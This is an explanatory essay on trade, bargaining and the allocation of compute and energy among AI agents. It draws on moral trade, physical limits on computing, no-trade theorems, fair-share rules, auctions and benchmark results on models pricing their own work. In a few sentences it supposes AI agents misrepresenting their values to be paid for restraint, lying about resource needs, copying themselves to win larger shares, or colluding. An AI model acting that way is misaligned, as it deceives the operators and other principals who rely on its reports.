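The value of a positional good, such as first place in a queue, depends on how an agent's share compares with the shares of others. A data centre can add chips to shorten the queue, but it can't put two agents first. If agents A and B care only about being ahead of each other, one's gain is the other's loss, so they can't make a deal. If A cares less about its place than B does, A can sell the place to B for energy.

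Some goods are valuable because they are originals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector can buy many of them because some owners would rather have the money. Perfect replicas wouldn't satisfy this collector, however cheap.

According to a forecast in Communications of the ACM, markets will last another thousand years, since they have already lasted at least 10,000, and computerised agents will handle most transactions. Under the same forecast, people will remain competitive because evolution made them so. People might therefore keep competing even if material scarcity nearly disappeared. AI agents would compete for rank only if their training or their principals gave them that goal.

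Agents can also gain from trading over time if delay matters more to some than to others. Suppose A and B each receive 5 units of compute and 5 of energy today and the same tomorrow, and each task uses one unit of both. A's tasks are worth half as much if it finishes them tomorrow, while B's are worth the same on either day. A borrows 4 units of each resource from B today and returns 5 of each tomorrow. A then finishes 9 tasks today and none tomorrow, for a total value of 9 instead of 7.5. B finishes 11 tasks over the two days instead of 10.

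Technology can shorten many delays, but no signal travels faster than light. In the economist Paul Krugman's analysis of trade between stars, discussed in Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade*, agreements travel much faster than cargo and competition tends to equalise interest rates. Trade becomes impossible at greater distances because the space between distant galaxies is expanding. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation spreads at a net speed of about 26% of the speed of light, signals from half of its final volume will be unable to reach its home galaxy.

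### Trade in restraint

If A and B had more compute and energy than they could ever use, neither would accept more as payment. They might still trade if each disliked something the other did.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes a trade between a vegetarian and an advocate of open-source software, neither of whom cares much about the other's cause. The vegetarian agrees to avoid proprietary software for a year, and in return the advocate avoids meat. No goods change hands, and a larger supply of meat or software wouldn't have given either of them what they wanted.

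AI agents could make similar deals. Suppose agent A runs experiments on simulated animals, which agent B's principal considers cruel, and B trains models on private letters, which A's principal considers wrong. Each agent values its own activity at 1 and the end of the other's activity at 3, so each gets 1 without a deal and 3 if both stop.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls such deals moral trade, which he defines in *Moral Trade* (2015) as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He points out that the usual economic definition of trade already covers it, because economists count moral preferences along with all others.

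This is trade without material scarcity, but it still involves scarcity in the broad sense. The vegetarian wants to keep her software and wants him to give up meat, while he wants to keep eating meat and wants her to give up the software. They can't satisfy all four wants, so each gives something up in exchange for the other doing the same.

Pelc also notes that in ordinary trade, someone who likes blueberries benefits if others prefer raspberries, because there is less competition for blueberries and more opportunity to swap. The vegetarian, by contrast, would rather everyone else were vegetarian too, even if this left her with nobody to trade with. If AI agents came to share moral views, they would therefore have fewer deals of this kind to make, but they would prefer that.

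Some deals that look like this do depend on material scarcity. Ord imagines a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each believes that their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two campaign donations together are worth $500 to their side, so each gains if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. But if both donors had unlimited money, they could fund Oxfam and their campaigns in full, and cancelling the campaign donations wouldn't free any money they needed.

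Restraint is also hard to sell if buyers can't trust the seller. Pelc notes that people have reason to misrepresent their beliefs and break their promises. In his surveys of about 4,300 Americans, large majorities seemed open to moral trade, and credibility was the most common practical worry. An AI agent could likewise pretend to value an activity so that somebody would pay it to stop.

If any unmet want counts as scarcity, then "trade requires scarcity" largely amounts to the claim that agents trade to get something. That claim still implies that fully satisfied agents will stop trading, but not that cheap energy and chips will end trade. People who predict that material abundance will end trade need the narrower sense of "scarcity", and in that sense it is false that trade requires scarcity.

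### Could AI end material scarcity?

Whether material scarcity ends depends on what agents want as well as what they have. An agent with a limited goal, such as checking forty proofs, may soon have all the resources it can use. But no finite supply will be enough for an agent that values every extra task as much as the last.

Physics limits how much computing an agent can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

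E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) puts at millions of times below what an average modern computer achieves. A kilowatt-hour could therefore pay for about 10²⁷ erasures, and engineers have a lot of room to make computing cheaper.

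The limit applies only to steps that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, mostly avoids it. But Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that physical errors still build up, and that correcting them means erasing bits. Each computation can therefore use very few resources, but large amounts of computing will still use some up.

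Since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, an agent might get more from its energy by waiting. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposed that advanced civilisations may be dormant until the universe cools, when each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Bennett and colleagues replied that the resource a civilisation uses up is order, not energy. Erasing a bit creates disorder, which can be moved into nearby matter that isn't yet fully disordered, and this works equally well today. Waiting brings no benefit until a civilisation has used up all the matter it can reach. Until then it has a reason to acquire more, including matter that would otherwise be useless. An agent with an open-ended goal would therefore not run out of uses for material resources any time soon.

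The total supply also seems to be finite. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing we do now can affect anything more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates that it shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, so agents could spend decades negotiating over distant galaxies and lose very little.

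In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimated how much energy a civilisation could bring back to one place. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. In a simplified model, only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is close enough for the energy to get back. The expansion of space weakens the radiation on the way, so only about an eighth of the energy from that volume arrives. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, which is enough to process about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Correcting for the matter in today's universe would roughly double the energy.

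The number of bits is enormous, but steady doubling would reach it. A computer that started with one bit would pass it after 400 doublings, which would take 600 years at one doubling every 18 months. Krauss and Starkman thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could continue for at most that long.

These results depend on cosmology. Barrow and Hervik showed in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* that information processing could continue forever in some universes, with energy drawn from slight unevenness in their expansion. But this only works without a cosmological constant, the form of energy that most cosmologists think is accelerating our universe's expansion. Ord notes that the standard cosmological model has strong support but isn't settled, and that his limits may not hold if a very different model replaces it.

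Cosmic limits won't affect AI agents for a long time. For now the agents depend on chips, power stations and the factories that make them. AI engineers might be able to redesign products around a shortage, as some AI researchers expect. Human brains show that a powerful thinking machine doesn't need rare materials, and there is a lot of open land for solar panels.

This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of one mineral will hold AI back for long, but a weaker reason to expect material scarcity to end. Finding a substitute takes time and compute that could have gone to something else, and the substitute uses resources of its own. If AI agents with open-ended goals become more numerous as energy gets cheaper, their demand for resources could grow as fast as the supply. AI could plausibly end material scarcity for people and agents with limited wants, but not for agents with open-ended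 goals.

### When every resource has an owner

Agents could still gain from trade even if every resource had an owner, nobody could produce any more, and every agent knew everything relevant to its decisions. A would still swap 3 of its 8 units of compute for 3 of B's 8 units of energy, and full knowledge would only help them find the deal.

But once both hold 5 of each, no further swap can help them both. If agents eventually make every deal that benefits all parties, any further gain for one agent will mean a loss for another. Some writers expect interactions in the distant future to become more hostile for this reason.

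How soon trade ends depends on how much the agents' circumstances keep changing. If A receives 8 units of compute and 2 of energy every day and B receives the reverse, they have a reason to swap every day. With perfect foresight and a way to enforce promises, they could agree to all the swaps in one contract on the first day. They would never negotiate again, but would keep delivering compute and energy to each other for as long as the contract lasted.

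Knowledge can also prevent trades. Suppose a power cut will hit either A or B tomorrow, with equal chances. The agent with power will finish 5 tasks and the other none. If both are risk-averse, they will agree to share the working equipment, so each finishes 2.5 tasks for certain. If they find out before agreeing that A will lose power, B has no reason to share.

But agents are unlikely to reach complete knowledge. Forethought suggests that even a very advanced society might be unable to find out whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy, so groups with different attitudes to risk could still trade. They could also trade because they value different places or differ in patience. Agents are also limited because, as Minsky points out, every mind has finite time and materials. An agent could know every fact about a mathematical problem but lack the compute to solve it, and would then have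 a reason to buy the answer.

### Bets between agents

Forethought expects superintelligent advice to reduce trade based on disagreement about the future, because investors who get such advice would disagree less often. An older result shows that even agents with different information may have no reason to bet against each other.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered traders who have already made every deal that benefits them all and then receive private information. For example, a grain trader might get a confidential report on the harvest. They proved that the new information gives the traders no reason to trade again if three conditions hold:

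- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- All the traders agree on how to interpret evidence. Formally, they assign the same probability P(x | θ) to seeing signal x if the true state of the world is θ.
- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is possible and acceptable to everyone. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Traders who share a common prior, meaning they started with the same probabilities for everything, always meet the second condition. But traders can also meet it if they initially disagreed about how likely a good harvest was, since they could have traded on that disagreement before the new information arrived.

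If betting is the only motive for a trade, someone else's willingness to take the other side suggests that the trade is bad for you. Milgrom and Stokey gave a numerical example, which can be restated as a bet on a storm. One of five signals occurs, and the table shows how often each signal comes with a storm in 100 cases.

| Signal | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
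| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

A can't tell signal 1 from signal 2, or signal 3 from signal 4. B can't tell signal 2 from signal 3, or signal 4 from signal 5. They consider a bet in which B pays A $1 if there is a storm and A pays B $1 if there isn't.

Suppose signal 3 occurs. A knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, so it puts the chance of a storm at 20 in 30, or two thirds. B knows only that the signal is 2 or 3, so it puts the chance of no storm at two thirds. Each expects to win, so both accept if they consider only their own evidence.

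Now suppose each also reasons about the other. If the signal were 1, B would know it and refuse, because a storm would be very likely. So if A knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, and B accepts, A should infer that it is 2. The chance of a storm is then only one in four, so A should refuse. Similarly, if the signal were 5, A would know it and refuse, so B should refuse when it knows only that the signal is 4 or 5. The two can therefore agree to the bet only when the signal is 3. Storm and no storm are then equally likely, so neither can expect to gain, and even a slightly risk-averse agent will decline.

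The theorem assumes that traders have already used up the gains from swaps like compute for energy. A and B start far from that point, so the theorem doesn't apply to their first swap. It does imply that once they have swapped, a private forecast about tomorrow's energy supply won't lead them to trade again. Better reasoning could therefore reduce speculation among AI agents without reducing their trade in compute and energy.

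The third condition is very demanding, and people trade far more in financial markets than the theorem suggests. Milgrom and Stokey also showed that price changes can reveal everything the traders know even though nobody trades. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their argument does not explain how the prices form, because it assumes every agent can already work out the equilibrium price.

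Copies of one AI model might meet the second condition better than people do, since they would tend to interpret the same evidence the same way. Current models would have more trouble meeting the third, because their probability estimates aren't always consistent. An agent that considers only its own evidence can lose to one that reasons further. When A knows that the signal is 1 or 2, a storm seems slightly more likely than not, so a naive A accepts the bet. But B accepts only if the signal is 2, and A then loses an average of 50 cents per bet.

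## How can AI systems divide limited compute and energy?

When chips or power run short, something has to determine which jobs run and which wait. The owner can assign resources directly, a scheduler can divide them by a fixed rule, or the agents can bid for them. Engineers have tried all three on shared computers since the 1960s. The best choice depends mostly on who knows what each job is worth and how much time there is to decide.

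### One owner and no prices

Suppose one company owned the data centre and both of the agents in it. The company could get the 300 forecasts and 200 proofs without trade by giving all the night chip-hours to the forecasting agent and all the day chip-hours to the proof agent. The agents wouldn't have to agree on a price, and neither could default on a trade.

The economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist by arguing that a firm has a role if it can organise transactions at a lower cost than the market (quoted in He, Chen and colleagues, *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026). For AI agents, part of the cost of a market is compute, because an agent has to spend tokens studying a job before it can bid sensibly.

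Central assignment usually means quotas and priority classes. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, suggested priority classes as an alternative to a "currency" for a shared computer at Stanford. The top class would contain only the main projects of the most important users, and it would start small enough for the machine to handle comfortably. This approach requires very little information because someone only has to decide which projects matter most.

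Pricing had attracted a lot of interest a few years earlier, but that interest faded quickly. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues write in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that the early schemes were complicated for the benefit they brought. Most shared computers also had a single owner and cooperative users.

But a single owner may still need prices. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe an internal market that Google tried years before the paper's release. They found that manual quotas work well for small, uniform systems but scale poorly. With many teams and many kinds of machine, the operator can't know how badly each team needs a particular cluster, or how much work it would take to move elsewhere. This causes shortages in some places and leaves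 machines idle in others. So by Coase's comparison, a market can be the better choice even inside a firm, if gathering this knowledge centrally costs more than running auctions.

### Fair shares of several resources

An operator that doesn't know what jobs are worth can still divide resources fairly. With one resource, it can give every agent an equal share and redistribute whatever some agents don't want. With several resources, it first has to define an equal share. If one agent mostly needs memory and another mostly needs processors, giving each half of everything wastes some of both.

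*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that compares agents by their dominant shares. An agent's dominant share is the largest fraction it holds of any one resource. The rule raises all the agents' dominant shares together until a resource they need runs out.

In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's jobs needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One of A's jobs uses 1/9 of the processors but 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. One of B's jobs uses 1/3 of the processors and only 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs x jobs and B runs y, their dominant shares are equal when

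2x/9 = y/3, or y = 2x/3.

The jobs must also fit in the cluster:

x + 3y ≤ 9 (processors)
4x + y ≤ 18 (memory)

Replacing y with 2x/3 in the processor limit gives 3x ≤ 9. A therefore runs 3 jobs and B runs 2. Together they use all 9 processors and 14 of the 18 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. If the operator had split the cluster in half, A could have run only 2 whole jobs and B only 1.

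Ghodsi and colleagues show that under this rule, no agent would do better with an equal split of every resource, and no agent can gain by lying about what its jobs need. Suppose A's jobs need 4 GB each, but A claims they need 5 GB. Each job then counts for more of A's share, so A can run only about 2.6 on average. If A claims 3 GB instead, the rule allows it 3.6 jobs of that size, but their 10.8 GB is enough for only 2.7 real ones. Removing the gain from lying is useful with AI agents because an operator often can't check what an agent says about its needs.

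The rule has two weaknesses that matter for AI. It ignores how valuable the jobs are, so a storm warning gets no more processors than a routine test. It also rewards an agent for splitting in two. If A opens a second account and the rule treats each account the same as B's, A's two accounts together run about 4.2 jobs and B runs 1.4. An AI agent can copy itself much more easily than a company can create another company, so an operator should count principals rather than agents.

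### Energy as one more limit

Limited energy counts as another resource in the calculation. Suppose the cluster's power supply can run only 7 of the 9 processors at once, and memory uses a negligible amount of power. Each of B's jobs now takes 3/7 of the power, which is more than its 1/3 of the processors, so power becomes B's dominant resource. Equalising dominant shares gives A about 2.7 jobs on average and B about 1.4. Two processors stay idle, so buying more wouldn't help either agent.

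If B halves the power its jobs use, processors become the limit again and both agents gain, with A returning to 3 jobs and B to 2.

An operator or government can also put a price on energy or carbon. This fixes the cost but leaves total use uncertain, whereas a cap does the reverse. He et al. treat serving capacity as a hard limit and a carbon price as an extra cost of each job. Under a carbon price, providers save money by running models more efficiently. For example, storing a model's weights as less precise 4-bit numbers can cut energy per token by roughly 40–75%.

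### Overuse of shared capacity

Without a price or a quota, agents tend to overload a shared system. PlanetLab was a network of computers that researchers around the world shared in the 2000s. Shneidman and colleagues report that the load on its machines reached many times their capacity. Some experiments gave inaccurate results and others wouldn't run.

Each job on a shared server delays the others. Suppose a server can finish ten jobs an hour on average. If eight jobs an hour arrive at random times, each takes half an hour on average, including the wait. If an agent adds a ninth job each hour, the average rises to an hour. The agent considers the hour its own job takes, but not the half hour it adds to each of the other eight, four hours in total. If an hour of delay costs $1, charging the agent $4 to submit the job would make it take that delay into account.

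Most AI companies charge by the token. He et al. point out that a flat price per token can't reflect delays, because two requests with the same number of tokens can delay other users by very different amounts. Companies partly correct for this by offering different levels of service. OpenAI, for instance, gives a 50% discount on work that can wait up to 24 hours. Users who choose the discount reveal that their jobs aren't urgent, and their work moves out of the busiest hours. A limit on the number of jobs would also shorten the queue, but it wouldn't identify which jobs could wait.

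### Honest bids in a second-price auction

An operator can find out which jobs are worth most by selling the chip time, but bidders may try to hide how much they would pay. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, removes their reason to hide it.

An agent can lose money by bidding too much, as in the earlier example, or miss a gain by bidding too little. If a chip-hour is worth $5 to the agent, but it bids $3 and its rival bids $4, it misses the $1 it would have gained by winning at a price of $4. Economists call honest bidding weakly dominant because no other bid does better, although others may do equally well.

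This argument covers a single item. An agent that wins some processors may have no use for them without memory and power, so it needs to bid on the whole bundle. The second-price auction can be generalised to bundles, with each winner paying for the loss it causes the other bidders. Stokely and colleagues rejected this auction for Google because the calculations are generally impractical on a large system. The auction also doesn't give one clear price for each resource, which teams need to plan ahead.

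Honest bidding is also the best policy only for an agent that has a good estimate of what the chip-hour is worth to it.

### From auctions of computer time to artificial economies

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer. The price changed with demand, and the organisers could give important projects better access. The auction also avoided the regular swings in use that often came with monthly allocation schemes.

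*Incentive Engineering* later applied the idea to memory inside a computer. Owners of storage space would rent it by auction to pieces of software. A piece that others relied on would charge them a fee to cover its own rent. If it couldn't pay, it would lose its space to something that could. The system would clear out unused data without a central program deciding what to keep.

In 1993, Wellman turned the idea into a general method for solving planning problems, called market-oriented programming, in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*. A designer lists the goods, gives each agent an endowment and a goal, then computes the competitive equilibrium of this artificial economy and uses it as the plan. Agents respond only to prices, so they don't need to know each other's goals or even that the others exist.

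In the basic price-adjustment loop, an auctioneer announces prices, each agent reports how much it would buy or sell, and the auctioneer raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. For one good, the new price is

p′ = p + α(D − S),

where p is the old price, D is the amount agents want, S is the supply and α sets the size of the steps.

Suppose agents have $200 in total to spend on 100 chip-hours. At a price of $1 they want 200 chip-hours, 100 more than are available. With α at 0.005, the price rises by 50 cents to $1.50. The agents then want about 133, so the price rises to about $1.67. The steps shrink as the price approaches $2, where demand is exactly 100. With α at 0.05, the price would jump from $1 to $6 and then keep swinging above and below $2.

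Wellman changed the loop so that each good had its own auction. An agent sent each auction a schedule of how much it would buy at every price, assuming other prices stayed the same. The auction found the price that balanced supply and demand, and agents revised their bids when other prices changed. The process stopped when no agent had a reason to bid again.

The loop reliably reaches equilibrium if a rise in one price never reduces demand for other goods. Compute and energy can violate this condition, because an agent that faces higher energy prices may run fewer jobs and need fewer chips. The loop may still reach equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed. In the earlier example, a price could move away from equilibrium because agents needed day and night chip-hours in fixed proportions.

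Equilibrium also assumes that agents take prices as given. Wellman noted that a designer can program agents to do this, even when there are so few of them that each could influence the price. That works for a company that writes all the agents. If the agents have different principals, each principal has a reason to replace its agent with one that exploits its influence on the price.

### Google's internal market

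Google's experiment used a related method with engineering teams as the traders. Each team received budget dollars and could buy or sell processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. In each bid, a team listed one or more bundles and the most it would pay. For example, a team could offer $100 for a set of processors and memory in one cluster or the equivalent in another. It would get one whole bundle or nothing.

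The software started with low prices and calculated which bundle each team would choose. If teams wanted more of a resource than was available, it raised that resource's price and recalculated, repeating this until no shortages remained. Stokely and colleagues report that this took only a few minutes with about 100 bidders and 100 resources. If every participant only buys or only sells, the process must end, because buyers drop out as prices rise. If some participants do both, it can in theory go on forever, although the researchers thought such cases were contrived. The method stops at the first set of prices that leaves no shortage, even if some resources remain unsold, and doesn't look for the best allocation.

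Starting prices depended on how busy each cluster was. One of the formulas multiplied a resource's normal cost by e^(2(u − 0.5)), where u is the fraction of the resource in use. A resource that normally cost $10 would start at about $22 in a cluster that was 90% full and $5.50 in one that was 20% full.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have meant rewriting software. Managers couldn't easily have known which teams would move and which would stay. Over three of the auctions, the median gap between winning bids and final prices fell from 0.9% to 0.1%, so teams seemed to be learning what resources cost. Some also learned to profit from price differences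 between auctions.

This is good evidence that prices can shift demand inside a firm. Stokely and colleagues call the improvement in overall use significant, but they don't compare the market with a better quota system, so the evidence doesn't show that an auction was the best remedy.

### Auctions from equal budgets

In a market, rich principals can outbid poor ones regardless of how useful their jobs are. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their AI agents would use to bid for a common pool of compute, data and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair distribution. The result should pass his envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

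Suppose A and B from the cluster example each get 100 credits to spend on the 9 processors and 18 GB. In equilibrium, a processor costs 20 credits and a gigabyte about 1.1. One of A's jobs then costs about 24 credits and one of B's about 61, so A can afford about 4.1 jobs and B about 1.6. Neither envies the other, because A could run less than half a job with B's resources, and B could run only about 1.4 jobs with A's.

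Dominant resource fairness gives A 3 jobs and B 2. B does worse in the auction because its jobs mostly use processors, which are scarcer than memory. The auction also uses all the memory, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB idle.

But the auction is easier to manipulate when there are few bidders. If B pretends that each of its jobs needs 2 GB of memory instead of 1 GB, the price of memory rises. A can then afford fewer jobs, so it needs fewer processors and their price falls. B runs 1.8 jobs instead of 1.6. With thousands of bidders, one agent's lie would hardly move the price. A fair-share rule is therefore safer in a small cluster, while an auction with equal budgets makes more sense in a large one, especially if users care much more about some jobs than others.

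Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a stronger agent may bid more skilfully or get more out of the same resources. An agent that needs half as much compute per job can do about twice as many jobs with the same credits. People without agents would also need some other way to take part.

Shneidman and colleagues explain that with a virtual currency, heavy users may run out of credits, others may hoard them, and giving credits to new users can cause inflation. They suggest using real money, which people already understand and can spend elsewhere. That would solve these problems but again give richer users an advantage.

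### Whether agents can price their own work

To bid well, an AI agent needs to know how likely it is to complete a job and how much compute the job will take. In theory, this knowledge could make a market much better than a fixed assignment.

Suppose solving a task is worth $20. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can solve 60% of tasks, while a better one costs $5 and can solve 80%, independently of which ones the cheap agent can solve. Giving every task to either agent alone yields an average of $11 per task after costs, and giving every task to both yields $12.40. If each agent can identify in advance which tasks it can solve, the cheap agent takes those it can do, the better one takes the 80% of the rest that it can do, and neither attempts the others. The average then rises to $16.20.

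*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models have this kind of self-knowledge. It asked six models to forecast their chance of success and token use on 93 software-engineering tasks, then compared the forecasts with real attempts.

The researchers also used each model's forecasts to calculate the lowest payment at which it should accept a task:

b = (c + 2(1 − p))/p,

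where c is the forecast cost in dollars, p is the forecast chance of success and 2 represents a $2 penalty for failure. The simulated buyer drew a maximum price at random between zero and $1. If the model's b was lower, it won the task at the buyer's price. Since b affected only whether the model won and not what it earned, asking for its true minimum was the best policy, as in a second-price auction. The last column below gives the profit of a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve.

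| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
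| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

GPT-5.2 could solve about four fifths of the tasks but earned almost nothing because it underestimated its chance of success. If its costs are close to zero, a model that estimates a 63% chance of solving a task has to ask for about $1.17, which is more than the buyer would ever pay. A model that estimates a 93% chance asks for only 15 cents.

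Gemini earned the most, although its forecasts would have been more accurate if it had stated its average success rate every time. It also expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. Overconfidence was profitable here partly because Gemini could solve most of the tasks and had no competitors in the auction.

Fradkin and Krishnan had all six models bid for 50 tasks in a working system, with the winning bidder attempting each task. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose overconfident, aggressive bids won it tasks that other models would have done better. When GPT-5.2-pro instead read the tasks and assigned them to the same six models without bidding, they solved 27. These differences are too small to show which method is better, but the results show no sign of the large advantage that the theory predicts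 for the market.

Giving each model a summary of its past results improved its forecasts. Average profit barely changed in the simulated auctions, but the working market solved 28 tasks with similar help. Fradkin and Krishnan expect the best systems to combine bids with a central score for each agent's reliability, much as advertising auctions combine bids with each advert's relevance. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may predict their own performance better. An operator can easily check this by asking agents for forecasts before letting them bid.

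### Buying and reselling unfinished work

When a task needs several agents in turn, the system must determine how much each should earn. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, tested a market in which agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. The customer pays only the last agent. A small neural network attached to each agent learned from experience how much to bid, so the market didn't rely on language models to judge their own abilities.

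Suppose a customer will pay $1 for a correct answer to a question. An answering agent spends 10 cents on writing the answer, so a file with all the necessary facts is worth 90 cents to it. It bids 80 cents. A search agent spends 20 cents on finding the facts, so if it expects to sell the file for 80 cents, the question alone is worth 60 cents to it. It bids 50 cents, and each agent makes 10 cents.

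The search agent gets paid even though the customer never sees its work. If it found useless documents, answering agents would bid less for the file and it would lose money. An agent's profit is what the next buyer pays, minus what the agent paid and the cost of its work. Prices therefore pass the value of the final answer back to every agent that contributed, without anyone calculating centrally how much each step mattered.

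Competition determines how much value gets passed back. Suppose two identical answering agents in a second-price auction both value the file at 90 cents and bid that amount. The winner pays its full value and makes no profit. The search agent gets exactly what its work was worth, which is why earlier theory assumed that every agent had an exact clone. But an agent that can't make a profit has no reason to take part, and its owner has no reason to create the clone. The same competition pushes down the wages of copied agents.

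A lone buyer causes the opposite problem. If only one agent can use the file, it pays nothing in a second-price auction, because the second-highest bid is zero. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, it soon learns to bid almost nothing. Either way, the search agent can't recover its 20 cents and stops searching. That may leave another agent further up the chain with only one possible buyer, causing the same problem there. The platform could pay sellers the full value itself, but Gemp and colleagues found that this would have cost up to 88 cents on a $1 task.

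They confirmed this in a simulated chain of translators. With one agent for each pair of languages, the market collapsed unless the platform subsidised it. With two slightly different agents for each pair, it worked under two of the four bidding methods they tried, and with four agents it worked under all of them. A healthy market of this kind therefore needs competitors that are similar but not identical. The agents also found the cheapest route, translating French to English through Spanish for 2 cents instead of directly for 50 cents.

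Gemp and colleagues then tried real language models. In News Market, agents searched four collections of invented documents, and a sales agent combined the results into an answer. In HotpotQA, agents had to find two relevant paragraphs among ten. The table compares the market, which used only the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a single agent that did the whole task with either that model or the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

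| Task | Method | Success rate | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| News Market | Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| News Market | Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| HotpotQA | Single agent, small model | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| HotpotQA | Single agent, large model | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| HotpotQA | Market of small models | 85.0% | 0.344 |

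On News Market, the market cost three times as much as the single small agent, but its success rate was 25 percentage points higher. It came close to the large model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the market cost eight times as much as the single small agent and did no better.

Most of the HotpotQA cost came from a central assessor, a language model that rated how useful each agent would be at every step. The trading agents cost only 0.019 cents per task. The market wasn't fully decentralised, because the assessor resembled a central planner. Replacing the best bidding method with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, cut the success rate to 40% on News Market and 58% on HotpotQA, both below the single small agent's rate.

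These two comparisons don't isolate the effect of the auction, because the market also split the work among specialised agents. A test on difficult mathematics problems comes closer. Agents bid either to improve a draft solution or to submit it, so the system revised a draft only when some agent valued revision more than stopping. The auction solved 74.8% of problems with an average of 0.28 revisions. An ordinary controller that decided when to stop solved 72.6% with 0.24, and always revising twice solved 71.8%. The auction seemed to direct compute to the problems that needed it. But it had a trained estimator of value, while the controller had only a written prompt, so some of the gain may have come from training.

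Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that their agents consider only the next sale and that they haven't tested the market against malicious bids or collusion. Agents that plan further ahead might try to drive a competitor out and then exploit the lone-buyer problem.

### Slow auctions and fast rules

An auction can also take too long. A system that serves a language model has to decide many times a second which requests to process and what to keep in memory. Wu and Deng (2026) argue in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that such a system can't in general value every token precisely, respond immediately and find the best allocation at the same time. To measure exactly how much one token in a prompt contributes, the system would have to run the model again without it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that means 1,000 extra runs, which would take far more compute than the original answer.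 Existing systems use rough signals instead, such as how much attention the model has given a token so far.

Operators have good reason to use different methods for different decisions. Google's market sold long-term quotas and left second-by-second scheduling to ordinary software. A data centre for AI agents could do the same by auctioning quotas for chips and power each week and using a fair-share rule to divide any capacity left idle between auctions. A weekly auction would give agents time to bid using what they know about their jobs, while the fair-share rule would need only a list of what each job uses.

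Auctions work poorly when needs change suddenly between them. If a storm forms on Tuesday, the forecasting agent may need chips that it didn't buy on Monday. The operator can hold some chips back for emergencies, but they may sit idle most of the time. It can also let agents resell their quotas, but then the forecasting agent has to find an agent with spare chips and agree on a price.

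## Do agents with unusual goals still have reason to bargain?

The forecasting agent and the proof agent want things that people also want, but writers on AI often imagine stranger agents, usually an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Bargaining theory applies equally well to such an agent, because the theory uses only the agent's preferences over possible deals. Whether the agent has reason to bargain depends on the structure of its goal, including whether it can ever have enough and whether it wants other agents to fail.

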